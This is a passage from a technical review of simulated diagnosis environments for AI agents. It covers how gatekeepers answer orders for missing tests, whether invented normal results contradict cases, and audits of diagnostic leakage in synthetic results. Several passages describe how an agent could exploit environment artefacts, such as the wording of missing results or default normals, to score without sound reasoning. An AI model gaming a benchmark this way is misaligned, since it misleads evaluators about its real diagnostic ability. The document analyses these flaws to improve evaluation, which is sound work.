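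But a failed order isn't evidence about the diagnosis if the cause, such as a broken machine, affects all patients equally. If a quarter of all electrophoresis orders fail for practical reasons, they fail for a quarter of patients with myeloma and a quarter of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.25, or 1, and the probability of myeloma stays at 30%. Some tests can fail more often than others, as long as each test fails equally often whatever the patient has. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings*, von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) use the standard term "missing completely at random" for data whose absence doesn't depend on any of the patient's measurements. They also note that physicians effectively decided what is missing from old medical records, so those records need statistical correction before they can be used to judge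 a new testing strategy.

Missing results in real care aren't always random either. A patient who feels better may not come back for a result, and one who is too unstable can't be scanned. These absences depend on the patient's condition, but no one who knew the final diagnosis chose them.

In MedAction, the agent reads that the equipment is "under maintenance" whenever the source case lacks the result, so the supposed breakdowns depend on which results the case author reported. The excuse also clashes with the instruction to look for a different diagnosis. A doctor whose laboratory can't run electrophoresis would send the sample elsewhere or look for other signs of myeloma, and would have no reason to think the disease less likely. In a later version of the environment, Hsu and colleagues more accurately tell the agent that a test is unavailable if it "is not part of this case's workup",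 but this makes the leak easier to use.

An environment could make the realism argument more convincing by also withholding some recorded results at random, so that the agent couldn't tell a practical failure from an author's omission. With the assumed figures for myeloma, hiding half of all recorded electrophoresis results would raise the likelihood ratio of "not available" from 0.07 to about 0.62. The probability of myeloma would then fall only from 30% to 21%. However, the agent would also lose real evidence. The diagnosing model's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points when *MedClarify* (2026) removed all laboratory findings from its cases, and by 16.6 points when it removed the imaging results.

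### No direct comparison of replies

No published experiment seems to have tested the same agents on the same cases with "not available" as the reply and again with a different reply. Nori and colleagues changed SDBench's reply after their pilot but did not report scores from before and after the change. The effect of this leakage on an agent's accuracy is therefore unknown.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing what a missing result tells an agent. Their agent ranked the correct disease group first in 20.7% of cases when given real laboratory results, 19.3% when given results written by a gatekeeper, and 19.6% when given none. But they used only the 721 patients whose records contained all five panels the agent could order, so it could never order an unreported test. In the condition without results, the agent received none for any patient, so their absence carried no information about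 the diagnosis. The agent also made little use of the laboratory results it did receive, which would have hidden most differences between replies.

Hsu and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. In one, a language model reconstructed an ideal work-up from each case report, so every test the agent ordered had a result. In the other, stronger models worked through the environment and sometimes received "unavailable". A model trained only on ideal work-ups diagnosed no better than the untrained model with a structured prompt, and it tended to get stuck when a case departed from the ideal work-up. Adding the second kind of data helped, but those attempts also included inconclusive results and changes of direction, so the improvement can't be credited to the "unavailable" replies alone.

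## When does an invented normal result contradict the true diagnosis?

An agent that receives "not available" can learn which tests the case author left out. Returning a normal result by default makes this harder, but some of these invented results are false, and the false ones tend to be for the tests that matter most for the diagnosis.

### Why builders use it

The rule fits in one line of a prompt and requires no medical knowledge. If the gatekeeper follows it, every agent that orders the same missing test gets the same answer. The answer is also usually right, because most of the tests an agent orders are for diseases the patient doesn't have.

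Suppose an agent orders ten unreported tests, nine for diseases the patient doesn't have and one for the disease he has. If each test is positive in 90% of patients with its disease and normal in 95% of those without it, a gatekeeper that always answers "normal" will be wrong 9 × 0.05 + 0.90 = 1.35 times on average. That is a good record overall, but the one test for the right disease accounts for two-thirds of the expected errors.

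Returning normal results for unreported tests also removes false alarms. Laboratories usually set a normal range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result. Real doctors must decide which abnormal results to pursue, so an agent that receives only normal results for irrelevant tests has an easier task.

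Other environments have a rule like AgentClinic's. *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from 506 Chinese medical records, whose gatekeeper rejects unclear requests and reports "no abnormalities" when it finds no result. Liu and colleagues restrict which tests can be ordered, but they also instruct their gatekeeper to answer "NORMAL READINGS" whenever a result is not in its data. Their doctor agent's prompt shows no list of tests, so the agent could presumably order *Brucella* serology and receive a normal result.

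Other environments do not invent normal results for missing tests. *ClinicalMC* (2026) describes an environment inspired by AI Hospital whose gatekeeper replies that the examination was not conducted. In *DynamicDx* (2026), the agent sees "not performed / not available" beside each missing test and is told not to infer a result.

### The serology order in numbers

Suppose the man with fever, weight loss and back pain mentions that he drinks unpasteurised goat's milk. The agent now gives brucellosis a probability of 40% and orders serology. Assume that the test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it is positive in 90% of people with brucellosis, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it is negative in 95% of people without it. Then:

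likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − 0.90) / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

A negative result lowers the odds of brucellosis from 0.67 to 0.07, and its probability from 40% to about 6.6%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 400 have brucellosis, and 40 of them test negative. Of the other 600, 570 test negative, so only 40 of the 610 patients with a negative result have the disease.

A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and would have raised the probability to about 92%. The real result would probably have been positive, but the invented one leaves the agent's estimate below 7%.

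An agent that reasons correctly from this evidence will now favour another disease, and the judge will mark its answer wrong. For this patient, the agent would get the point by ignoring the result and keeping its first guess, even though that is worse reasoning.

A blood culture could still lead the first agent to the right diagnosis, as it could after a "not available" reply. If a culture grows *Brucella* in 70% of patients with the disease and, through laboratory error, in 0.1% of the others, a positive result would raise the probability of the disease from 6.6% to about 98%. The agent may well order one, since doctors take blood cultures for many unexplained fevers. The agent is less likely to recover when the case was proved by a test that doctors order only on strong suspicion, such as a biopsy of a particular organ, because the false normal result has just removed that suspicion.

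An invented negative isn't always false, since by these figures a real test would have missed one in ten patients with brucellosis. A gatekeeper that writes results to fit the diagnosis can make the opposite error, typicalization, which replaces a patient's unusual real finding with the textbook one.

### Other ways to contradict the case

Serology is a second test for a disease that the doctors had already proved by culture. The sample case in Schmidgall and colleagues' AgentClinic paper offers another example. A 45-year-old man has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and a CT scan of his lung arteries shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking one of them. The file contains no ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares airflow and blood flow in the lungs and is an alternative for patients who can't have the dye used in CT. A normal scan makes an embolism very unlikely, so an invented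 normal result would conflict with the CT. The file has no ultrasound of the leg veins either, but many patients with an embolism have a normal one, so an invented normal result there would do little harm.

An invented normal result on a test for complications or severity can mislead an agent without ruling out the true diagnosis. If the man with brucellosis has an infected spine, an MRI scan would probably show it. An invented normal scan would leave his back pain unexplained and suggest a milder illness. The agent might then correctly name brucellosis but miss the spinal infection, which needs longer treatment.

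Chronic conditions cause trouble because authors often mention them in a single phrase. Suppose the same man has had poorly controlled diabetes for ten years, and the report gives no value for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. A normal HbA1c would contradict his history. Symptoms can also conflict with a default. Fang and colleagues use fixed vital signs as defaults, so a patient who complains of fever can get the same temperature as one who doesn't.

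C-reactive protein, a blood protein, increases with most infections and many other kinds of inflammation. A raised value does little to identify the disease, so a case's author may leave it out. A false normal result is still misleading. If C-reactive protein is normal in 20% of patients with brucellosis and 60% of patients with myeloma, the invented result divides the odds of brucellosis relative to myeloma by three. It also makes most other infections seem less likely.

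Finally, some results have to agree with one another. The blood panel that Schmidgall and colleagues print from a hospital record lists sodium at 142, potassium at 4.2, chloride at 104 and bicarbonate at 30, all in millimoles per litre. It also lists the anion gap, which helps doctors detect excess acid in the blood. Adding sodium and potassium and subtracting chloride and bicarbonate gives 12.2, which matches the reported gap of 12. If the bicarbonate were missing and the gatekeeper supplied a typical normal value of 24, the calculation would give 18.2, so the invented value would contradict the other four results despite being normal on its own.

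### A word among numbers

In the same printed exchange, the agent receives more than twenty measurements besides a haemoglobin of 13.9 grams per decilitre and a platelet count of 294. If its next order returned only the words "Normal Readings", the change in style would suggest that the result wasn't in the file. The agent could then treat the reply as "not available" and draw the same conclusions about what the author or the doctors had left out. An agent that missed the clue would take the result at face value. Part of the difference between the two agents' scores would come from recognising how the environment words missing results.

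The clue is weaker in AgentClinic's exam-based cases, where real results can also be words. The file for the embolism case lists troponin, a marker of heart damage, as "Normal" and D-dimer, a marker of clotting, as "Elevated", so an invented "Normal Readings" would stand out much less.

An agent that sees many patients has more chances to learn such habits. AgentClinic's tools include a notebook that the agent keeps from one case to the next. The instructions forbid notes about particular diseases, but one sample note is about how useful the measurement agent's information was. The rules would therefore allow a note saying that "Normal Readings" usually means a missing result. Schmidgall and colleagues don't report whether any agent wrote such a note.

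Builders can remove the clue by making all the results look alike. Tang and colleagues do this in ClinDEF by banning exact numbers from every report, but that also removes the detail that separates a slightly raised value from a dangerous one. The alternative is to invent numbers. Zhu and colleagues gave some of their gatekeepers the unit that real results most often used for each test, so that the invented values would match. A gatekeeper that invents numbers must choose a specific normal value and keep it consistent with the rest of the panel.

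### Normal only for "unrelated" tests

ClinDEF's compromise is to return "normal" only for tests unrelated to the disease, which should prevent the false negative serology. But the gatekeeper needs the diagnosis to decide that a test is unrelated, so a normal result, like a "not indicated" refusal, gives the agent some information about the diagnosis.

The effect is largest for mediocre tests. Rheumatoid factor, for example, is an antibody found in many people with rheumatoid arthritis and in some without it. If the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, and the agent gives a patient with painful joints a 30% probability of rheumatoid arthritis, a real positive result would raise that probability to 67% and a real negative would lower it to 13%. But the gatekeeper, following its rule, might report a positive result for 95% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and a normal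 one for 98% of the others. A positive result would then raise the probability to 95% and a normal one would lower it to 2%, making a weak test almost decisive.

An agent could exploit invented normal results by ordering one test for each organ and treating every normal result as a sign that the disease lies elsewhere. Real patients' results are harder to interpret, since a long infection can disturb liver tests and a healthy person can have a slightly abnormal one.

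The rule also works badly when the patient has a second illness. Diabetes is unrelated to brucellosis, so the man's HbA1c would come back normal even though he has diabetes. Tang and colleagues instruct the gatekeeper to use "existing patient information", but the prompt they print has fields only for the disease description and the doctor's order. Unless the gatekeeper receives the patient's history some other way, it can't take his diabetes into account.

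Like electrophoresis, C-reactive protein could count as related or unrelated to brucellosis. The example replies in the prompt include a C-reactive protein result "within normal range", which could make a model more likely to answer "normal".

Tang and colleagues had five clinicians review 200 simulated cases. The clinicians found 99% free of leakage and all but 13 (93.5%) clinically coherent. They counted leakage only when the patient or the gatekeeper directly disclosed the diagnosis, so a suspiciously clean pattern of normal results would not have counted. The team also replaced the model behind the patient and the gatekeeper with two others, and the ranking of 15 doctor models stayed nearly the same. All three gatekeepers followed the same rule, so this comparison reveals little about how the rule affects scores.

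### False normals in published error analyses

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often default-normal replies contradict the true diagnosis, in AgentClinic or elsewhere. In the nearest check on AgentClinic, three clinicians read 20 dialogues and rated the realism of the test results at an average of 6.3 out of 10. They commented on missing values, including the levels of two clotting factors that are low in haemophilia. The clinicians were asked how realistic the results were for the tests ordered, and the printed instructions don't mention showing them the case file. A clinician without the file could easily rate a falsely normal result as realistic.

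False normal results could partly explain why GPT-4's accuracy in AgentClinic fell when it was given more turns. Its accuracy rose from 25% with 10 turns to 52% with 20, then fell to 43% with 30. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer conversation was harder for the model to process. More turns also give an agent more chances to order tests the case doesn't report and receive misleading results. The paper doesn't separate these two explanations, and with about 200 cases, some of the fall may be chance.

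False normal results probably matter less in the study by Liu and colleagues because their doctor agent ordered few tests, averaging about 0.8 per case in one large set of runs.

Fan and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They checked 242 requests to AI Hospital's gatekeeper and found it between 98.2% and 100% accurate, depending on which model played the doctor. They counted a response as accurate if the gatekeeper understood the request and returned the matching result. A gatekeeper that found nothing on file and reported "no abnormalities" could therefore score perfectly even if the patient's real result would have been abnormal.

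They also sorted 219 of GPT-4's misdiagnoses by cause. In 99 cases the model had failed to order an important test, in 52 it had focused only on complications, and in 68 it had judged the evidence wrongly. None of these categories covers misleading replies from the environment. If a doctor model ordered a reasonable alternative test and received a falsely normal result, its misdiagnosis could fall in the first group because it hadn't ordered the test on file, or in the third because it had drawn the wrong conclusion.

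The same uncertainty affects AI Hospital's main comparison. GPT-4 scored 29.4 out of 100 for its diagnoses when it had to gather the information itself and 58.9 when it received the full record. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to poor questioning and poor choice of tests, which probably explain most of it. But GPT-4 could also receive invented normal results when it ordered its own tests, whereas the full record contained only real results. Nobody has measured how much of the 29.5-point gap comes from the invented results.

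## How is a synthetic result made to fit the case?

If every missing result defaults to normal regardless of the patient, some results can contradict the case. The alternative is to base each result on the patient's file. Some builders give the file to a general-purpose language model and tell it to write a plausible result. Others train a model on hospital records to predict what a test will show.

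### Prompting a general language model

Zhu and colleagues print the whole prompt they used to imitate SDBench's gatekeeper. It tells a language model that it holds a patient's case file and must report the result of each requested examination as it would appear in the hospital record. If the file has no result, the model must write a realistic one that fits the case. It must return only the result, in the style of the earlier results. The prompt ends with the case file, the results reported so far and the name of the new examination.

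When the agent orders serology for the man with brucellosis, the model writes a result that its training text makes likely after a file with a positive culture, rather than looking one up in a table of antibody levels. It might write "1:640 [abnormal]", because most descriptions of culture-proven brucellosis report a high titre.

The ban on explanations is meant to stop the model from adding a phrase such as "consistent with active brucellosis", which would reveal the diagnosis to the agent. One of the smaller gatekeepers that Zhu and colleagues tested still used interpretive words in 3.6% of its results. When it chose the unit itself, it matched the real record only 41–43% of the time. Most of these differences were harmless because the two units gave the same number, but glucose was an exception. A normal glucose is about 5 millimoles per litre, or about 90 milligrams per decilitre, so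 an agent that overlooks the unit could badly misread the result.

The prompt Tan and colleagues print for ClinicSim is similar, but it has a place only for the patient's profile, not for earlier results. Unless the program supplies those results some other way, the model writes each new one without access to the ones it has already generated.

Prompting needs no further training. But textbooks and case reports mostly describe typical patients, and prompting does not ensure that the model's numbers match the spread of results in a real hospital.

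### Training a model on hospital records

DiagGym, by Qiu and colleagues, is a world model, meaning one trained on real records to predict the result of any test for a given patient. Its formula is:

next result = Φ(order | earlier results, profile)

Φ is the model, and the bar means "given". The profile contains the patient's main complaint, medical history and final diagnosis. The earlier results are a list of every examination so far and what it showed. The list starts empty, and the program adds the new result after each order, so later results can depend on it.

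Qiu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and trained it on 114,239 patient records from MIMIC-IV. These covered 4,897 diseases, with an average of 29 examinations per patient. For each examination, the model received the profile, the earlier results and the name of the test, and had to reproduce the recorded result. Training adjusted the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

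loss = −Σ log Φ(recorded result | order, earlier results, profile)

The sum covers all the examinations in a record. DiagGym treats every result, even a number, as text and writes it in small pieces called tokens, so the probability of a result is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

This loss is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the records. Suppose serology is positive in 90% of the recorded patients with a certain profile. A model that gives a positive result a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it 99% has a higher average loss, 0.47, because it incurs a large loss on the one patient in ten whose test is negative.

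In one example, the patient has pain that has moved to the lower right of the abdomen. The agent orders a blood count, and DiagGym returns a high number of neutrophils, white blood cells that increase in bacterial infections. The agent then orders a CT scan, and DiagGym describes a swollen, fluid-filled appendix with signs of inflammation in the fat around it.

DiagGym would have fewer relevant training examples for *Brucella* serology, because brucellosis must be rare at the single American hospital behind MIMIC-IV. The result would therefore depend largely on Qwen2.5's earlier training. DiagGym's training records consist of physical examinations, laboratory and microbiology results, and radiology reports, so an order for a bone biopsy would be unlike anything in them.

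### How closely DiagGym's results match real ones

Qiu and colleagues set aside 35,548 examination records for testing, from 863 patients who each had a different disease. For comparison, they prompted several open language models to do the same task as DiagGym.

In the consistency test, each model generated a patient's full series of results, basing each result on the earlier ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then checked whether the series fitted the patient and had no contradictions. Three physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, did the same for a random sample of 100 cases. For the physicians' ratings, the table counts a series as consistent if at least two of the three accepted it.

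| Model | Consistent according to GPT-4o | Consistent according to most physicians | Wasserstein distance from real values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 96.90% | 95% | 0.128 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 88.81% | 54% | 1.336 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.40% | 44% | 1.839 |
| MedGemma-27B | 89.87% | 74% | 16.936 |

DiagGym came first on every measure, but GPT-4o rated the prompted models far more favourably than the physicians did, and it ranked Qwen2.5-72B second while the physicians ranked it last. An automatic consistency score is therefore weak evidence that physicians would accept a prompted model's results. The physicians said that DeepSeek-v3 often extrapolated too far from the diagnosis and history and wrote findings that were too severe. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added findings with little connection to the disease, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, occasionally contradicted itself.

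The Wasserstein distance measures how far a set of generated values is from a set of real ones. To calculate it for haemoglobin, one could sort 100 real values and 100 generated values from lowest to highest, pair them in that order, and average the gaps. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the values so that the unit is roughly one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If haemoglobin has a standard deviation of 2 grams per decilitre (g/dL), a distance of 0.128 means an average gap of about 0.26 g/dL, and 1.336 means about 2.7 g/dL. The scores in the table are averages over 24 common laboratory tests, and a few extremely wrong values can largely determine them. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-v3 is 0.39 to 3.02.

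This measure ignores which patient has which value. Randomly shuffling the real haemoglobin values among the patients would give a distance of zero, even though nearly everyone would have somebody else's result. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave the model each patient's real earlier results and compared the result it generated next with the recorded one. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o rated similarity at an average of 3.57 for DiagGym and 2.58 for DeepSeek-v3. The physicians' averages were closer together, at 4.49 and 4.09.

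The comparison left out proprietary models because they were too slow and expensive for training an agent, which needs a very large number of results. DiagGym produces a result in about half a second on one graphics processor, while DeepSeek-v3 uses a total of about 63 seconds of processor time across 16 processors. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist, so the gap in quality may have narrowed.

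### Adding time and treatment

DiagGym doesn't track time or take treatments as input. *EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does both. Its dataset comes from 110,513 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, with about 17.5 million events. Its model receives the current time, basic facts such as the patient's age and sex, the diagnoses for the stay and the reasons for them, and the history of events so far. When the agent orders a test, the model generates a result and adds it to the history. A drug or procedure produces no immediate result, but it also enters the history and can change later results. If the man with brucellosis received antibiotics, for example, a later test could show less inflammation.

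Mu and colleagues tested the model on 579 stays. When it had the real history up to each point, 80.6% of its numerical predictions were within 25% of the recorded value. The share fell to 71.6% when it had to generate a whole stay from its own earlier results, because errors built up. GPT-5.2, a general OpenAI model prompted to do the same task, scored 78.9% and 67.4%. A strong general model may therefore be closer to a trained one at predicting numerical results than the DiagGym comparison suggests.

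A margin of 25% is wide for substances that the body controls tightly. If the true sodium is a normal 140 millimoles per litre, any value from 105 to 175 counts as correct, so a model could replace a normal value with a life-threatening one and still be marked correct. With a margin of 10%, EHRWorld scored 47.5% on whole stays and GPT-5.2 scored 43.5%.

The trained model had a much larger advantage on results reported in words, such as those of bacterial cultures. Mu and colleagues scored these with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false findings and missed ones. Over whole hospital stays, EHRWorld scored 0.91 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.55. Some of that difference may come from EHRWorld having learned how one hospital words its reports. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes another model, PatientWM, whose evaluation included three clinical datasets from outside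 the MIMIC databases. Testing on outside data is a better check on whether a model works beyond the hospital that supplied its training data.

### Tests that nobody ordered

All these comparisons need a recorded result, which an unreported test doesn't have. Qiu and colleagues, for example, calculated the Wasserstein distance for each test only from patients who had that test. Mu and colleagues kept only events that had taken place. A model can do well on such data and still be wrong about the patients for whom the gatekeeper would use it.

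Imagine 100 patients with brucellosis and back pain whose written profiles are alike. Their doctors press on each patient's spine and order an MRI scan for the 40 who find it painful, but don't record the reason. The scans show a spinal infection in 24 of the 40, or 60%. Suppose scans of the other 60 would have shown an infection in 6, or 10%.

A world model trained on these records will learn that 60% of scans show an infection, because the records contain only the 40 scans. The model will look accurate when researchers test it on new records from the same hospital, because about 60% of those scans will also show an infection. But when an agent orders a scan for one of the unscanned patients, the model will report an infection six times as often as it should.

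The error can also be in the opposite direction. Doctors may skip serology once a culture has confirmed brucellosis, and order it mainly when the culture is negative or the illness is unusual. If those patients tend to have lower antibody levels, the model will learn titres that are too low for a man with a positive culture.

The problem would disappear if the profile included everything that influenced the doctors' choice of tests, because tested and untested patients with the same profile would then be comparable. Hospital records rarely include all of those influences. A second review, *Medical world models* (2026), makes the general point that a model built on hospital events must separate changes in the patient from effects of how the hospital observed the patient.

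If nobody did the test, physicians can still judge whether an invented result is consistent with the case, but this shows only that the result is believable. If every patient with brucellosis received a textbook titre, each series of results would look consistent, but none of these patients would test negative, as some real patients do. To measure the error directly, researchers would need data from patients who all had the same tests whatever their doctors suspected, and neither DiagGym nor EHRWorld had such data.

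### Should the generator know the diagnosis?

DiagGym, EHRWorld and SDBench's gatekeeper all receive the diagnosis, because a result generated without it could contradict the case. For the serology order, suppose a generator has only the man's three complaints, and 2% of patients with these complaints have brucellosis. If the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the generator should return a positive result 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of the time. It would report a negative result in about 93% of runs, even though the man has the disease. With the diagnosis, it would report a positive result 90% of the time.

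The generator could also infer the disease from the positive culture if that result was in its input. Zhu and colleagues trained one small model to work with or without the diagnosis by hiding it in half of the training examples. A generator given the diagnosis might reveal it, although in their tests the line naming the diagnosis made little difference.

In a simulation that covers several days, giving the model the diagnosis can also let later information affect earlier results. EHRWorld takes its list of diagnoses from the discharge summary and uses it from the first hour. If a patient caught pneumonia on the fifth day, the model already has that diagnosis when it generates a white-cell count for the first day, so the count may show signs of an infection that hasn't started.

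### A random value or the most likely one?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible result. The builder can have it draw a result at random according to those probabilities, or always return the most likely one. Serology misses about one in ten patients with brucellosis. Among 1,000 such patients, random draws would give about 900 positive results and 100 negative ones, while always choosing the most likely result would give 1,000 positive ones. The test would then appear never to miss anyone, and an agent could treat a negative result as proof that the patient doesn't have the disease. Tan and colleagues' request for the "most CONSISTENT" result pushes a model toward the most likely result.

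Zhu and colleagues drew each result at random five times, and EHRWorld also draws its results at random. Random drawing helps only if the model's probabilities are realistic. Qiu and colleagues measured the spread of generated numbers as their variance divided by the square of their mean. The spread was 5.31 for real results and 4.65 for DiagGym's. It was only 1.21 for Qwen2.5-72B, so that model's patients were too much alike. DeepSeek-v3's spread was 24.56, but that figure is very uncertain.

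The drawback is that the result depends on luck. Two agents who order serology for the same man have an 18% chance of getting opposite results unless the environment stores the first result and reuses it.

### Keeping orders consistent with one another

Storing results also lets the program return the same value when a test is ordered again, provided it recognises the test under another name. A world model may not do this reliably without stored results. When a patient had the same examination more than once, Qiu and colleagues kept only the earliest result, so DiagGym had little data from which to learn how a second measurement relates to the first. The stored value should be reused if a test is repeated within minutes, but after a week of antibiotics a model that tracks time, such as EHRWorld, should generate a new one.

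The results of different tests also have to be consistent with each other. DiagGym's main safeguard is to base each new result on the earlier ones. It also groups related measurements into panels, such as the complete blood count, and writes each panel as one text, so that later values in the panel can depend on earlier ones.

EHRWorld accepts several orders at once, as a real hospital does. Its formula is:

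P(all results | patient, orders) = P(result 1 | patient, orders) × P(result 2 | patient, orders) × …

Each result depends on the patient's history and on the full set of orders, but not on the other results from the same moment. Suppose the model considers it equally likely that a patient has lost a lot of blood or none. In the first case, haemoglobin would be 8 grams per decilitre and haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, would be 24%. In the second, they would be 14 grams per decilitre and 42%. Under the formula, the model draws the two values separately, so half the time it will combine a value from one case with a value from the other. If it drew haemoglobin first and then used that value to draw haematocrit, they would match. A program, rather than a language model, could calculate any value that follows arithmetically from others, such as the anion gap.

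Stored results cause another problem when several agents work on the same case. Suppose one agent orders an MRI scan, and the generator invents a spinal infection. A second agent orders only a blood test for inflammation. If the generator doesn't use the scan result when it produces the blood result, the blood test may come back normal despite the severe infection, and a third agent that orders both tests will then receive conflicting results. If the generator does use the scan result, the first agent's order affects how ill the patient is for every other agent. Results written in advance avoid this problem for the tests they cover.

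### When should a decisive finding appear?

Nori and colleagues make their gatekeeper hold back decisive findings until the agent orders the exact test. In the brucellosis case, a general order for a spinal MRI could return a finding of damage to two vertebrae and the disc between them, which several infections can cause. Only a test aimed at the organism, such as a culture or serology, should identify *Brucella*.

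The rule controls when a decisive finding appears but not whether the environment may invent one. Suppose the agent orders a culture of the man's bone marrow, which his doctors never did. *Brucella* grows in marrow at least as readily as in blood, so the result that best fits the case is a positive culture. This invented result would confirm the diagnosis and look as convincing to the agent as the real blood culture. A stricter builder could allow decisive findings only from the source case and report every other confirmatory test as inconclusive, for instance because the sample was too small. But an agent that saw this reply often enough could learn that "sample too small" means the test isn't in the source case.

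## Do synthetic results give the diagnosis away or weaken the evidence for it?

A gatekeeper that is given the diagnosis and writes synthetic test results could reveal the diagnosis without naming it. To check for this in SDBench, Nori and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, some real and some synthetic. The reviewers looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations of results, and decisive findings that appeared too early. They flagged eight responses as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

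### What zero leaks in 508 responses allows

The review found no leaks in 508 responses, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.6%. If each response leaks independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)^508, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%.

An encounter involves many responses. The physicians who attempted SDBench's cases made an average of 6.6 questions and 7.2 test orders per case, or about 14 requests. At the upper limit, the chance of at least one leak in an encounter is:

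1 − (1 − 0.0059)^14 ≈ 8%

The same formula gives about 12% for the 63-year-old woman's case, in which the agent made 21 requests. These are the highest rates consistent with the review, and the true rate may be far lower.

The calculation assumes that leaks are equally likely in every response. This favors the gatekeeper, because copying a real finding from the file leaves less room for error than inventing one. Nori and colleagues don't report how many of the 508 responses were synthetic. If half were, the limit for synthetic responses would be about 1.2%. If only 20 were invented results of confirmatory tests, such as biopsies, the limit for those would be about 14%.

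A larger problem is that the reviewers judged responses one at a time and had no real results to compare them with. The woman's transcript contains two synthetic results that would probably pass such a review, even though they add strong evidence for the diagnosis. The invented biopsy shows foamy cells that are positive for a marker called CD68 and negative for another called CD1a. One turn earlier, the agent had named this combination as proof of Erdheim-Chester disease. The biopsy also shows very few cells containing IgG4, which counts against the main rival diagnosis. The invented X-rays show the same hardening in the bones of both legs, another typical sign of the disease.

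Both synthetic results report findings from tests the agent ordered, without interpreting them, and they may match what her doctors would have seen. But a real needle biopsy sometimes misses the diseased tissue or collects only scar tissue, so a gatekeeper that always returns a textbook specimen makes the test look more reliable than it is. The agent also received a real and very informative BRAF result in the same reply, so it might have reached the diagnosis without the synthetic results.

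ClinDEF's review counted only direct disclosures of the diagnosis and could have missed some of those. Tang and colleagues settled disagreements among the five clinicians by majority vote, so a disclosure that only two of them noticed would not have counted.

### Comparing synthetic results with real ones

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues published HINDAUDIT, an audit that makes the missing comparison. They took tests that a hospital had performed, had several models write new results for them, and measured how strongly the real and synthetic results pointed to the patient's diagnosis. Synthetic results should point to the diagnosis more strongly than real ones if they leak it, and less strongly if they weaken the evidence.

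The data came from 27,489 emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV, one per patient. The team used the 50 most common disease groups, leaving out injuries, mental disorders and patients whose diagnosis seemed to be known before they arrived. They used about 80% of the cases for training and split the rest between validation and testing. The models generated results for 460 of the test patients, about nine per disease group.

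Each model worked from up to three versions of the patient's file:

- **Full file:** the history from the discharge summary and the final diagnosis, as in most environments of this kind.
- **History only:** the same history without the line that names the diagnosis.
- **Complaint only:** the patient's sex and main complaint.

The history-only version is needed because doctors write discharge summaries after they know the diagnosis. A simple text classifier that read only these histories picked the right disease group for 55.9% of patients, compared with 40.0% for a classifier that read all of the patients' real examination results. Hiding the diagnosis line from a gatekeeper therefore leaves much of the answer in its file. Comparing the full file with the history shows the effect of the diagnosis line alone, and comparing the full file with the complaint shows the effect of everything the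 doctors wrote with hindsight.

To measure how much the results reveal about the diagnosis, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers only on real laboratory results. The main one is a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each test. It uses the values of the 300 most common laboratory measurements, whether the laboratory marked each as abnormal, and which ones are missing to give a probability for each of the 50 disease groups. A second classifier uses boosted decision trees, which can also learn thresholds and combinations, such as a high value on one test that matters only if another is low. The team then applied both classifiers, unchanged, to the synthetic results.

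This design misses clues that appear only in synthetic results, because the classifier was trained only on real ones. If a gatekeeper gave every patient with pancreatitis the same odd glucose value, the classifier would not link that value to the disease, but an agent trained in that environment could learn to.

### The effect of telling the model the diagnosis

Zhu and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for success before each test. They designed each test after seeing the outcomes of the previous ones, but they reported every result. In five of the tests, they looked for leakage through synthetic laboratory results. The table gives differences in percentage points. "Accuracy" is how often the classifier ranked the right disease group first, and "probability" is the average probability it gave to the right group.

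| Source of the synthetic results | Comparison | Measure | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on hospital records | Full file against real results | Classifier's accuracy | −8.0 (−11.3 to −4.6) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | Full file against history only | Classifier's accuracy | +0.7 (−0.4 to +1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | Full file against real results | Probability | −14.3 (−17.2 to −11.4) |
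| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted (same test) | Full file against complaint only | Probability | +1.7 (+0.7 to +2.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | Full file against complaint only | Diagnostic agent's accuracy | 0.0 (−1.5 to +1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | Full file against real results | Probability | −11.7 (−14.6 to −8.9) |

None of the five tests met its criterion for leakage. In every comparison with real results, the synthetic ones pointed less strongly to the diagnosis, even though the model that wrote them had been given the diagnosis.

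The line naming the diagnosis had its largest effect on the small trained classifier, raising its accuracy by 1.35 points. The effect is small but probably real, since the interval, from 0.3 to 2.4 points, excludes zero. For the prompted Qwen2.5-14B, the line made no measurable difference to the probability of the right disease.

The history had a clearer effect. With the full file instead of the complaint alone, the probability of the right disease rose by 1.4 to 5.9 points for every model that the team tested both ways, with the largest increase for DiagGym. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a trace of hindsight, but synthetic results should reflect the patient's disease, as real ones do. The increase would be a problem only if it made synthetic results more revealing than real ones, which never happened.

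### How much of the signal survives

Signal retention is the share of the diagnostic information in real results that synthetic results keep. The formula is:

signal retention = (p_synthetic − c) / (p_real − c)

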